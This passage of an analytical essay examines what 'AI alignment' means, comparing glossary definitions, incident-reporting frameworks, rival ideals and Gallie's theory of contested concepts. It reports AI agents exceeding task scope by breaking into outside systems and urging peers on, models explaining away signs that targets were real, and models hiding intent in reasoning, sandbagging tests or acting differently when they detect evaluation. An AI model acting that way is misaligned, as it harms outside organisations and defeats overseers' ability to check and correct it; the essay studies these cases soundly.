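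The unchanged entry is only weak evidence that participants' views on the meaning of alignment stayed the same. People revising a long document mostly rewrite the parts that have become outdated. Between the two conferences, AI agents spread rapidly and misuse incidents multiplied, so a participant who had changed her mind about the meaning of alignment would have had more urgent comments to make.

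The safety report's entry changed more. The 2025 entry referred to human "intentions or values", which could be those of developers, operators, users, specific communities or society as a whole. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added norms and left operators off the list. Operators are probably still covered, because the new list begins with "such as" and so gives only examples, and under the same glossary a company that adapts a model for its own website is a developer.

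Adding norms could matter more. The word "or" joins the targets, so each new target gives a system another way to be aligned, and also another way to be misaligned, since the entry on misalignment has the same three targets. Suppose a company designs a counselling chatbot to keep its users talking for as long as possible, which breaches the professional norms of human counsellors. To call the chatbot misaligned under the 2025 wording, a critic would have had to appeal to somebody's values, but under the 2026 wording the breach of a norm is enough. However, Bengio and colleagues don't indicate whose norms count. Their sentence about developers, users and society still mentions only intentions and values.

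The 2025 glossary also had an entry for "deceptive alignment", which it defined as misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at first appears benign. The 2026 glossary has no such entry. The term may have confused new readers, since it describes a kind of misalignment. Readers will still find "alignment" used in more than one sense. Bengio and colleagues define pluralistic alignment as an approach to development that tries to represent and balance the preferences of different groups. In this definition, alignment is something developers do rather than a propensity of the system, and its target is preferences, which the main entry for "alignment" doesn't mention.

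In the 2025 edition, the experts wrote that they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported a high degree of convergence on core findings, namely that capabilities have improved faster than many experts expected, that evidence for several risks has grown and that risk management remains insufficient. None of these findings concerns what alignment means, so experts can accept them all without agreeing on exactly where the problem begins.

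### Intent in law and in incident reports

The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase "alignment with human intent", which gives a target but again leaves open whose intent. The law may not need more precision. As Christodorescu and colleagues describe the Act, its risk levels depend mainly on how people use a system, and for general-purpose models on factors such as the computing power used in training and the number of business users. An official can check these without deciding whether a model is aligned.

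Companies that report misalignment have to decide, case by case, what counts as misalignment. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR published operational definitions in 2026 that count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it leads to harm. METR's definition appeared in August, in its investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's followed three weeks later in a framework for reporting misalignment in its models.

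METR called the hacking a misalignment incident. One of the AI agents had written that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope of its task. It then wrote that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing the same thing and that they should continue. This is an easy case for a definition based on intention because the agent's own reasoning referred to the limits of the task, so the investigators didn't have to work out what people had wanted.

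Other cases are harder, and the same paper explains why. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the intention in advance, people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended afterwards. If Mark had been horrified by the polarisation and insisted that he never meant to cause it, his recommender might count as misaligned under the working definition, even though the program, its objective and its effects would be the same.

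The paper recommends judging alignment against intentions fixed beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. Its example is an AI that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called the AI aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone who judged by results would have to call the AI misaligned decades after it had finished its work.

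Under this rule, Mark's recommender is not misaligned if engagement was his only stated aim. Ted's program is misaligned because he decided before building it that he wanted no racial bias. BlueDot Impact's social media companies are a borderline case. They wanted profits but told their systems to maximise engagement, so the verdict depends on whether an investigator considers the companies' broader goal or the instructions they gave.

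The definitions from OpenAI and METR fit the Singapore working definition well. All three compare what an AI does with what somebody intended, and none requires a theory of human values. They come closest to a shared specification of any definitions in these documents, since they specify the object and the target and give investigators something to look for. The OpenAI and METR definitions are not independent, though, because METR was investigating an incident that involved OpenAI. They also define misalignment, in order to decide what to report. A lack of reported incidents therefore doesn't show that a model is aligned, since it might not have been examined carefully.

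They don't entirely settle whose intentions count either. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot, its answer is what the user intended but what the developer tried to prevent. The word "unauthorised" suggests that the developer's rules should prevail. That is a natural choice for a company reporting on its own models, but a user whose chatbot refused a lawful and reasonable request might disagree.

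## Whether the main rival meanings are compatible

In a paper presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Jha and colleagues argue that a realistic change to an AI system can be progress under one meaning of alignment and a setback under another. If progress under one meaning always helped with the others, it would hardly matter which one researchers used, because a team that made chatbots more reliable would also be making society better off and an AI takeover less likely.

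Their argument has a precursor in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, an organisation concerned with AI's effect on human autonomy. Grietzer (2024), drawing on internal writings by Jha, listed six problems that different people called "the alignment problem":

- Preventing AI agents from developing aims of their own and taking over.
- Making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people.
- Making AIs good at solving problems as their users or designers specify them.
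- Ensuring that AI strengthens human agency and doesn't erode it.
- Getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function.
- Ensuring that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society.

Whether these problems compete depends partly on facts about AI. Grietzer describes a view from the late 2010s, the "Berkeley Model", on which an advanced AI agent either has a human utility function or will try to take over. If that were true, teaching machines human values would both prevent a takeover and secure a good future, so people working on these problems would all be working on the same thing. Grietzer doubts this view. People can treat their friends well without knowing everything those friends care about, so a safe machine might not need a full account of human values. A machine could also understand human values perfectly without acting on them.

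Grietzer called the six problems related but distinct, and suggested that they might need different treatments. Two years later, Jha and colleagues made the stronger claim that the three ideals they worked with compete with one another.

### Three ideals

Each ideal gives its own answers to the questions of what is aligned and what it is aligned to.

| Ideal | What is aligned? | To what? |
|---|---|---|
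| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure locally | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems deployed in realistic settings | Some outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The outcome that a very advanced AI works to bring about | Any outcome that doesn't involve a takeover |

Under *task reliability*, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Jha and colleagues put the InstructGPT paper's sense of "aligned" in this category, along with research on making image captions accurate. The definition is so demanding that a translation program that gets one idiom wrong is slightly misaligned. BlueDot Impact would instead call the program slightly incompetent.

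Under *social judiciousness*, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. Jha and colleagues say such harm can come from biased or unreliable training data, and from powerful or malicious people who use AI for their own ends.

Under *takeover avoidance*, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The fear is that a machine more intelligent than people will have goals that conflict with theirs, and will hide those goals until nobody can interfere. Read literally, the definition also covers a thief's crude program for stealing passwords, even though it poses no risk of takeover. Jha and colleagues evidently have only very advanced systems in mind.

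They don't claim the list is complete. Hua Shen's team proposed bidirectional alignment, in which people also adapt to AI, and this doesn't fit comfortably under any of the three.

Mark's recommender is aligned in the sense of task reliability but misaligned in the sense of social judiciousness. It presumably raises no issue of takeover, since polarisation was a side effect of pursuing its objective. But a system can meet one ideal and fail another without the ideals conflicting, just as a car can be fast and uncomfortable without speed conflicting with comfort. To show a conflict, Jha and colleagues need to identify a change that moves a system closer to one ideal and further from another.

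### Two sources of conflict

They find that the meanings conflict partly because people fear different kinds of harm. Some harms come from *incompetence*. A predictive-policing program may learn shallow or biased associations from its data and send officers to the wrong places, and the obvious remedy is to improve the program or stop using it. Other harms come from *misdirected competence*, where a system is good at something people don't want it to do. Researchers who fear a takeover always fear misdirected competence. Those concerned with society may fear either kind of harm, since Mark's recommender did its damage by working well.

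Jha and colleagues' main example is the reduction of *hallucinations*, the false statements that language models make up. Researchers concerned with society have reason to want fewer, because people may believe and repeat them. Reducing them also improves task reliability. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also have a more accurate picture of its own situation, including who is testing it and how. If its goals conflicted with its developers', it could use this knowledge to scheme against their oversight or to "sandbag" (deliberately do badly on a test). Someone worried about takeover might therefore oppose the improvement unless it came with specific countermeasures.

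The weakest step is the inference from fewer false statements to greater ability. Developers can also reduce false statements by training a model to admit when it doesn't know something, which adds nothing to its knowledge. People who fear a takeover also have their own reasons for wanting models to tell the truth. If the real worry is greater ability, it applies to almost any improvement in AI, not only to reducing hallucinations.

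The other source of conflict is the difference between producing wanted behaviour, which Jha and colleagues call *positive alignment*, and avoiding unwanted behaviour, or *negative alignment*. They class task reliability as positive and the other two ideals as negative. In a footnote, they point out that the two kinds can look identical in logic. Let D(a) mean that the system does a, and W(a) that its developers want it to do a:

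Positive: for every a, D(a) → W(a)

Negative: for every a, not W(a) → not D(a)

These formulas are equivalent because each rules out exactly the cases in which the system does something unwanted. Jha and colleagues conclude that the difference must be in how much behaviour an evaluator examines. Checking whether a system performs a fixed task is fairly easy, but nobody can list everything it ought not to do.

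They may have conceded too much. "The system does what we want" more naturally means W(a) → D(a), that the system does whatever the developers want, which is not equivalent to the negative formula. A switched-off machine never does anything unwanted, but it also does nothing the developers want. The two aims therefore differ even for an evaluator who can examine everything, and developers will make different choices depending on which aim they care about more.

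Jha and colleagues' example of this kind of conflict also involves hallucinations. Training a model to do better on mathematical tests might make it hallucinate more, and they report that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released in 2025, hallucinated more often than the company's GPT-4.5. This comparison doesn't show that the training in mathematics was responsible, because the models differed in other ways. It also fits a little awkwardly with the earlier example, in which greater ability came with fewer false statements rather than more. Both can happen, so the effect of reducing hallucinations on a model's other abilities probably depends on how developers reduce them.

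A better example is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers may train a model to keep this text inoffensive. Jha and colleagues cite research by OpenAI in which such training could lead a model to hide its intent while still behaving badly, making the bad behaviour harder to detect. The developers would get the text they wanted, but people looking for early signs of a takeover would lose some of the evidence.

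Even people with the same worry may want opposite changes. Some researchers fear *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over their lives as AI does more. One of them might try to make chatbots less flattering, perhaps by giving them better access to established facts, so that users don't drift into private delusions. Another might object that a chatbot that overrules its users gives too much power to the company that built it, and prefer a non-judgemental one. Jha and colleagues suggest that the better-informed chatbot could be worse for takeover avoidance, and the non-judgemental one worse for social judiciousness.

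### How often the ideals conflict

A moderate critic could accept all these examples but reply that they are exceptions, and that in practice the ideals mostly complement one another. Jha and colleagues find this objection more plausible than the claim that there is no conflict at all, and they offer some support for it. Removing harmful material from training data may reduce both social harm and the risk of takeover, with little loss of usefulness in the model. Evaluations by outside organisations may help guard against takeover, backdoors hidden by a dishonest developer, and products that don't work well enough.

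They nonetheless reject the objection, because evaluations vary so much in subject and method. An official who doesn't know that "alignment" has several meanings might order a test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the public's real concern is demographic bias. That would waste money, but it wouldn't show that the ideals conflict. Testing for self-copying doesn't make the model more biased, and an official with a large enough budget could order both tests. Jha and colleagues are right that the ideals compete for attention, as any two worthwhile projects do. To show that one ideal can undermine another, they need examples like the hidden reasoning.

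They add that anyone who claims the ideals are broadly complementary owes an argument for it, and that they have found none in the published literature. But the moderate critic has already granted that there are some conflicts, so the disagreement is about how common and how serious they are, and Jha and colleagues have no figures either. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure a single trade-off. They defend this on the grounds that researchers must know what the ideals are before they can measure conflicts between them, and propose two questions for later work:

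- How often does reducing hallucinations measurably increase the capabilities a model would need for scheming or for hiding its goals?
- Does improving a model's awareness of its situation go together with a greater capacity to sandbag on safety tests?

Both questions are about what a model *could* do. A model might become better able to scheme without becoming more inclined to, so a positive answer would show a risk rather than a harm. The sandbagging question is also only about a correlation. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so awareness and the capacity to sandbag could rise together even if neither contributed to the other. A convincing test would need to change one while holding the model's other abilities roughly constant.

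The closest measurement concerns a different pair of aims. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that making small open models more truthful weakened their refusal of harmful requests, and that a modified training method largely removed this effect. Some conflicts between aims may therefore come from a particular training method and disappear with a better one.

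How much the ideals conflict may also depend on the kind of system. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* proposes a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread into more settings and affect more varied groups of people. It contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can state AlphaFold's objective exactly, and few people have opposing interests in how a protein folds. Neither is true of a chatbot that serves millions of people in many countries. If the hypothesis is correct, a critic who thinks of narrow scientific tools and a critic who thinks of chatbots could disagree about how often the ideals conflict and both be right.

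### Whether conflict rules out a common concept

Jha and colleagues draw their strongest conclusion from the existence of trade-offs alone. If a change helps with one ideal and sets back another, they write, "there cannot be any single ideal which unifies them". They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which can't both be true of the same object, unlike "red" and "square".

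Comparing the three ideals to an object being red all over and green all over goes further than their evidence, because no object can be both. They have argued that certain *steps* bring a system closer to one ideal and further from another, but they have not argued that meeting all three is impossible. A machine that reliably does its job, does no damage to society and has no goal of taking over is at least conceivable, even if developers can't improve all three qualities at every step.

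Ideals that can't all be met together may still be versions of one idea, as with fairness. Some courts use risk scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Critics of one such tool, COMPAS, found that it was more likely to overstate the risk for black defendants and to understate it for white ones. Others replied that its scores were accurate for both groups, in that a given score meant the same chance of arrest whatever the defendant's race.

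Both sides could be right. Suppose a tool gives every defendant either an 80% or a 20% chance of being arrested again, and these figures are accurate. In group A, 50 out of 100 people score 80%, so police will arrest 40 of the high scorers and 10 of the low scorers again. In group B, only 25 out of 100 score 80%, so police will arrest 20 of the high scorers and 15 of the low scorers again. Among the people whom police will not arrest again, the average score is 32% in group A but about 25% in group B, so those in group A get worse scores on average even though every score is accurate.

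*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that this problem is almost unavoidable. Unless a scoring method predicts perfectly or the two groups are rearrested at the same rate, it can't meet three conditions at once: scores are accurate within each group, people who will be arrested again have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who won't. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

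This conflict is much more severe than any in Jha and colleagues' paper, because it concerns the end result and not just the steps towards it. Yet Kleinberg and colleagues describe the conditions as variants of the same general goal, that the scores should work equally well whichever group a person belongs to. The theorem rules out a single specification of fairness that satisfies everyone, but it doesn't show that people who defend different conditions are talking about different things. If they were, they would have had much less to argue about in the COMPAS case.

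A single concept can have parts that conflict, as health does. A painkiller may let a patient with arthritis exercise again while raising her risk of a heart attack, but we still treat health as one concept. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call words like "healthy" multidimensional because whether they apply depends on several underlying respects. According to Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, how democratic a country is likewise depends on several things, including its elections, turnout, civil liberties and independent courts.

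To say who is healthier overall, a speaker needs some way of combining the respects. D'Ambrosio and Hedden model this with an *aggregation function*, which takes a ranking for each respect and produces an overall ranking. They think a context will often allow several such functions. Suppose Bill has great joints and a mediocre heart, and Suzy has somewhat worse joints. If Suzy's heart gets better by tiny amounts, she will at some point become at least as healthy as Bill, but no exact point seems to be the right one.

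If "aligned" works like "healthy", task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance could be different respects in which a system is more or less aligned. People could then share the concept and still disagree about which of two chatbots was better aligned, because they weighted these respects differently. One would also expect trade-offs between them.

But "aligned" may not work like "healthy". D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss a rival account on which "large", said of a city, has two senses, one about population and one about area. They reply that a speaker can also use "large" in a way that depends on both. For "aligned", the question is whether researchers accept one another's ideals as respects in which a system can be aligned. A heart specialist agrees that someone with failing lungs is unhealthy. On BlueDot Impact's definition, by contrast, effects on society don't in themselves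 count towards alignment, however much weight one gives them.

The ideals also apply to different objects, whereas a person's heart and joints belong to the same person. This difference in objects is better evidence that "alignment" has several senses than the trade-offs are. "Healthy" also has related senses, because a diet is healthy in a different sense from a person, whether or not diets and people conflict.

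Jha and colleagues provide some evidence of common ground. They argue that disagreements about alignment aren't purely moral, because almost nobody wants an AI takeover, and that researchers who prefer another ideal must therefore find a takeover implausible. If so, those researchers would presumably agree that an AI that did try to take over was misaligned.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* is a more direct counterexample, because it gives a single definition whose parts trade off against each other. It uses an idea from economics, the *principal-agent problem*, which arises when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). A value alignment problem, as the paper defines it, can arise when people delegate tasks to an AI and either the AI's objective differs from their true objective or one side knows something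 the other doesn't. Misalignment can vary along three axes: how well the formal objective captures the true one, how well people can observe and check the system, and whose interests count. Giving more people a say improves alignment on the third axis but can make the objective harder to state. Describing the objective better may require more data and a more complicated system, which is harder for people to check.

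So a definition can unify aims that trade off against each other, but this one has drawbacks. It can't settle whether a system is aligned overall, since a system is only ever aligned to some degree and for somebody. It also assumes that an AI has no values except the ones its makers program into it. People who fear an AI takeover worry that training will produce goals nobody chose, so they might not recognise their problem in this definition.

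### Models that acted on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They were not told which systems were off limits.

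Anthropic changed its mind about whether the incidents were misalignment. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three cases known at the time as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had done what the test asked while mistaken about where they were. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models' alignment. The September assessment called the models' actions misaligned. It found that the models had pursued the task recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real.

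Under task reliability, whether the models were aligned depends on what the developers wanted. The developers told them to find a hidden piece of information, and the models kept trying to do that. But the developers plainly didn't want them to break into strangers' computers, so by this standard the models were misaligned. They would have been misaligned even if they had made an honest mistake, because task reliability counts any shortfall in competence as misalignment. It therefore can't capture the difference between the July and September verdicts, which depended on whether the mistake was honest.

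Social judiciousness is hard to apply to these incidents. They harmed outsiders, but four break-ins are not obviously a trend in society, and they happened in tests rather than ordinary use. Neither source of harm that Jha and colleagues list fits well, since nobody was using the models maliciously and biased training data wasn't the evident cause. Someone who judged the models together with the faulty test environment, the missing safeguards and the people who failed to notice for months would probably still call the whole arrangement misaligned. On that view, what was going on inside the models matters less.

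People concerned with takeover care most about the models' goals. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight, so the incidents aren't mainly what takeover avoidance is meant to exclude. However, the models worked towards a harmful effect in the real world, which is all the literal definition requires, and a system that pursues its task regardless of the damage is at least a bad sign. There was also weak evidence that one model's statements didn't always match its internal state. A researcher could reasonably say that the models weren't misaligned in this sense and still find the incidents alarming.

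All three ideals favour some of the same remedies, such as sealing off test environments properly. They may differ on how well a model should understand its own situation. In July, Anthropic wrote that such awareness helps a model make aligned decisions, and one of the models did stop once it concluded that its target was real. Better awareness might have stopped the others sooner, which would have improved task reliability and benefited the organisations they broke into. But a model that can reliably tell a test from the real world can also behave well in tests and badly outside them. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, two newer models acted harmfully less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the result doesn't establish how they would behave outside a test.

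## Whether alignment is an essentially contested concept

Some disagreements about a word continue even after people notice that they mean different things by it. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that people will endlessly dispute the proper use of words such as "art" and "democracy", and that their arguments can still be rational. If "alignment" is such a word, better research won't produce a consensus definition.

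Gallie's test for an essentially contested concept is stricter than the common use of the term for any concept that causes a lot of argument. In *When I say essentially contested concept*, a short article for medical educators, Bowker (2026) stresses that not every contested concept qualifies. Medical educators have similar arguments about "competence" and "professionalism".

Hardly any scholars seem to have applied Gallie's test to the word "alignment". Writers on AI who use it usually apply it to the values a system should follow, or to "general intelligence". The verdicts below are therefore new, with no established literature to support them.

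### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie imagined a sport like skittles in which teams compete to be called "the champions". There are no points or judges, and the title belongs to whoever plays best. Good bowling involves speed, direction, height, swerve and spin, and each team specialises in one. At any moment, one team has the most and the loudest supporters, but the other teams' supporters go on calling their own team the true champions and try to win people over. All the supporters could agree about how fast and how straight every ball was and still disagree about who deserved the title.

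Democracy is one of his real examples.

| Condition | What it requires | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | The word credits something with a valued achievement | People usually call a policy democratic to approve of it |
| Complexity | The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | It includes the power to remove governments, equal access to office and active participation |
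| Ranking | People can reasonably put the parts in different orders of importance | One person puts elections first, another participation |
| Openness | What counts as the achievement can change in ways nobody can predict | Democrats raise or lower their targets as circumstances change |
| Recognition | Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some appreciation of their criteria | Parties use the word both to attack and to defend |
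| Exemplar | All sides derive their use from an original example whose authority they accept | They look back to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality |
| Useful rivalry | Competition plausibly helps to develop the original achievement as well as possible | Gallie was unsure, because it might only inflame conflicts |

Gallie's definition consists of the conditions from praise to recognition. He added two further conditions, the exemplar and useful rivalry, to meet the objection that the teams may only think they are playing the same game, when one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. In that case they have different aims and nothing to argue about. A word that covers two separate ideas can cause as much argument as an essentially contested one, so we can't tell from the amount of argument which kind of word it is.

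### Praise, complexity and openness

"Aligned" is usually a word of praise. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes alignment as an aspiration that is "fairly unobjectionable in principle". But people who define alignment by intentions can call an assistant aligned without approving of what it does, since an assistant that faithfully helps a poisoner is intent aligned with the poisoner.

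Some engineers want "alignment" to be a neutral term. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) classes value alignment as a type of system requirement, meaning something stakeholders need a system to do, and objects to treating it as part of safety. A missile, for example, can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous. "Misaligned" is also a rather weak term of blame. Bristow and colleagues call it a euphemism when it refers to a biased automated decision that affects someone's chances of getting a job or a loan.

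Gallie explained that people have a reason to fight over a classification when it confers an honour. When they are only classifying facts, it is absurd to insist on one scheme if another is logically just as good. Two engineers who used "aligned" neutrally could both describe Mark's recommender as aligned with Mark and not with the public, and they would have nothing left to dispute. Gallie's condition that the term express praise therefore holds for some uses of "alignment" and not for others.

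Alignment fits Gallie's complexity condition well. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but OpenAI and Meta have ranked these aims differently.

Gallie's account fits alignment less well when applied to the whole field. In his bowling example, every player must attach some importance to each part of the game, since nobody can bowl with speed alone. But a team that trains a model to write accurate image captions may attach no importance to preventing an AI takeover. It may see that as somebody else's subject rather than a minor part of alignment.

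The use of the word "alignment" has clearly changed. Researchers first applied it to machines smarter than humans, and now also apply it to chatbots and AI agents. Jha and colleagues list several newer varieties, including "thick", "socioaffective" and "decolonial" alignment. However, Gallie meant that the same achievement can take unexpected forms. A word can also gain an unexpected use for a different thing, as "mouse" did when it came to refer to a computer device.

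### Whether the rivals recognise one another

Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotyped camps, which they call Ethics and Alignment. The camps certainly know about each other. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Other researchers objected that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and too little on harms AI was already causing. Since then, people on one side have called worries about extinction a fetish or a pseudo-religion, and people on the other have dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues".

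Gallie requires each side to be aware of the other and to have some appreciation of the standards the other uses. Bristow and colleagues find that the two communities have different academic cultures and in many cases haven't substantively interacted, so they can easily talk past each other.

Alignment also differs from Gallie's example, in which every team's supporters claim that their own team are "the champions", because "alignment" is the name of one of the teams. A researcher who studies racial bias in face recognition and attacks "the alignment people" usually doesn't claim to be doing the true alignment research. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that people who raise social concerns don't always do so under the heading of alignment. However, proponents of "thick alignment" do seem to want to claim the term, as does the blogger who complained that people had invented it for a much narrower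 problem than the one companies now apply it to.

Many other researchers don't appear to be contesting the definition. Reviewers found that authors often switch between "intentions", "preferences" and "values" without comment, and someone who hasn't noticed the difference can't be defending one against the others. So some theorists meet the condition of recognition, but most people who use the word "alignment" probably don't.

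### Whether they share an exemplar

Gallie's exemplar can be a single original team or a whole tradition, but every contestant has to accept its authority. For alignment, the obvious candidate is early work on advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller trace research on AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They credit a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda of five problems, including avoiding negative side effects and overseeing systems whose work is hard to check.

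Some work on language models does descend from this tradition. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who each published an influential account of alignment in 2018, both co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. They could reasonably say that training a chatbot to follow instructions adapted the original aim to new circumstances, much as Gallie's speed bowlers adapt to an unfamiliar alley.

Other uses of the word may have different origins. Jha and colleagues find that the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in work on avoiding takeover, but they add that the sense of doing a task reliably is close to the everyday meaning of "alignment". A researcher who aligns captions with pictures could have taken the word from ordinary English. Language processing also had its own older sense of the word.

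The Ethics camp also has separate roots, which Bristow and colleagues trace to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies. Some of its members believe that a corrupt ideology is behind the Alignment camp's whole agenda. They know the early writing on superintelligence but reject its authority, which Gallie's criteria would require them to accept.

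An older and less divisive candidate for the exemplar is Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about the purposes people put into machines, together with the story of King Midas. Authors with different interests cite one or the other. But both describe failures, whereas Gallie's exemplar is an achievement that later players try to live up to. Nobody has built a superhuman AI that researchers could agree to call aligned. Requiring an achievement may be too strict, though, since Gallie counted demands and aspirations as well as successes as part of the democratic tradition.

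Philosophers disagree about how much a shared exemplar can explain. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a book-length study of Gallie's thesis, Pennanen (2021) prefers a broad reading on which a tradition can count as the exemplar, and reports several objections that still apply to this reading. Ernest Gellner argued that people choose their exemplars because they already share an ideal, so the exemplar explains nothing. Mark Criley pointed out that a single example can illustrate several concepts. King Midas illustrates both greed and a badly worded wish, so two people can invoke him without sharing a concept.

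Criley also thought that overlapping examples might be enough for a dispute to be about one concept. Takeover researchers and chatbot developers might share the example of Midas. Chatbot developers and researchers on social harm might share Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly got to post abuse. No example would be common to all three groups, but they might still be arguing about the same concept.

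*Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) defends Gallie and makes the exemplar central to the theory. As Pennanen explains it, Evnine thinks a contested term applies to whatever stands in the right relation to the examples that shaped its history. On one well-known theory, the word "gold" similarly refers to whatever is the same substance as the original samples, even if its users have false beliefs about gold. If Evnine is right, comparing definitions of alignment isn't enough to show whether two researchers share a concept. They could share one despite conflicting definitions, or use identical definitions for different concepts if their usage goes back to different sources.

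Researchers who study AI takeover and the language-model researchers who took the term from them could therefore plausibly share an exemplar, but it is implausible that everyone who uses the word does. By Gallie's test, "alignment" across all its uses looks more like a word that covers several ideas, though it may include a narrower concept that is essentially contested.

Researchers could still come to share an example of alignment. Pennanen discusses a suggestion by the legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Jeremy Waldron that shared examples may emerge during an argument instead of preceding it. Five competing companies already pursue something like helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If critics came to treat assistants built on these aims as the standard case of alignment, later disputes could start from that example.

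### Whether the rivalry is useful

Gallie's speed bowlers became so fast partly to win supporters from the team that bowled straight. He suggested that it is a sign of a rational contest when a fine performance by one team makes even the committed supporters of another take notice.

Some results in alignment research pass this test. OpenAI's finding that a model can learn to hide its intent matters both to people who fear an AI takeover and to anyone who trains chatbots. A researcher who studies takeover might welcome a less biased hiring program, but it would give them no reason to think differently about takeover. The narrower dispute again looks more like a contest over one concept than the wider one does.

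Competition also has drawbacks. Bristow and colleagues report that many in the Ethics camp believe work on existential risk diverts money and attention from present harms, and that some in the other camp deny this. Gallie accepted that a contest could leave everyone involved worse off, and that its benefits might not then justify it. Nobody has measured whether competition over the meaning of "alignment" has done more good than harm, so this condition remains unproven.

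### Contested values and a contested word

People disagree about values. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word gets its meaning from its use in a particular activity. A user and a chatbot may both talk about fairness but apply quite different criteria. "Fairness" and "harm" are both good candidates for essentially contested concepts.

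"Alignment" need not be an essentially contested concept just because people disagree about values. People argue about what the law should be, but they mostly agree on what obeying it means. Similarly, "acts in accordance with the values of the people it affects" could be a clear definition even if those people never agreed about their values. They would agree on the definition but disagree about which systems satisfied it.

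Because people's moral beliefs vary widely, Gabriel concludes that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their differences, rather than to discover the true moral principles. On this view, moral disagreement is part of the problem that alignment research has to deal with and gives no reason to doubt what that problem is.

People can also agree on the moral questions and disagree only about the word. Two people might both deplore the polarisation caused by Mark's recommender and agree about every moral question it raises. One could still call it misaligned while the other, perhaps a student of BlueDot Impact, called it an aligned system that needed better governance. Moral disagreement is easy to find, but it is therefore weak evidence about whether the word "alignment" is essentially contested.

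### Why lasting disagreement proves little

An observer can't tell from the length of an ongoing dispute whether it will ever end. People argued for a very long time about whether whales were fish, but that dispute is mostly over. A dispute might continue because the concept makes agreement impossible, but confusion, stubbornness, missing evidence and money can also prolong it. Researchers have argued about "AI alignment" for only about a decade, so the dispute isn't even very long.

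Gallie was unclear about how strong his claim was. Pennanen notes that Gallie called the disputes "apparently endless" in some places and "inevitably endless" in others. The weaker claim is that argument doesn't in fact settle them. The stronger claim is that no evidence or argument could settle them even in principle, and observing that people still disagree can't establish this.

According to Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu, who compare Gallie's criteria with those of his commentators, Gallie called his approach both a hypothesis and a set of semi-formal conditions. If it is a hypothesis, a concept that met all seven conditions but whose users came to agree would be evidence against it. If it is only a framework, applying it to "alignment" describes the dispute without predicting anything.

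Some critics also see a paradox in essential contestability, because rivals who accept the same exemplar and understand one another's standards could use that common ground to settle the dispute, while rivals without it may not be discussing the same thing. Gallie would reply that people can share an exemplar and weigh its features differently, but he offers no way to measure how much they need to share.

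Pennanen concludes that attempts to firmly establish that essentially contested concepts exist have arguably failed. He proposes studying how people use a concept, in particular to persuade others where reasonable people can disagree, instead of looking for a special structure inside it. On this account, "alignment" might be contested in a parliamentary debate, where calling a product aligned could affect how the law treats it, and uncontested in a laboratory where everyone uses the same benchmark.

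Part of the dispute over alignment also depends on facts. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the camps are divided partly because they disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Gallie contrasted essentially contested concepts with competing scientific hypotheses, which accepted methods usually settle decisively in the end. Evidence about loss of control could settle this disagreement in the same way. It wouldn't by itself determine what "alignment" means, but people who became convinced that a takeover was likely, or impossible, would probably change how they used the word.

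### Alignment as an empty signifier

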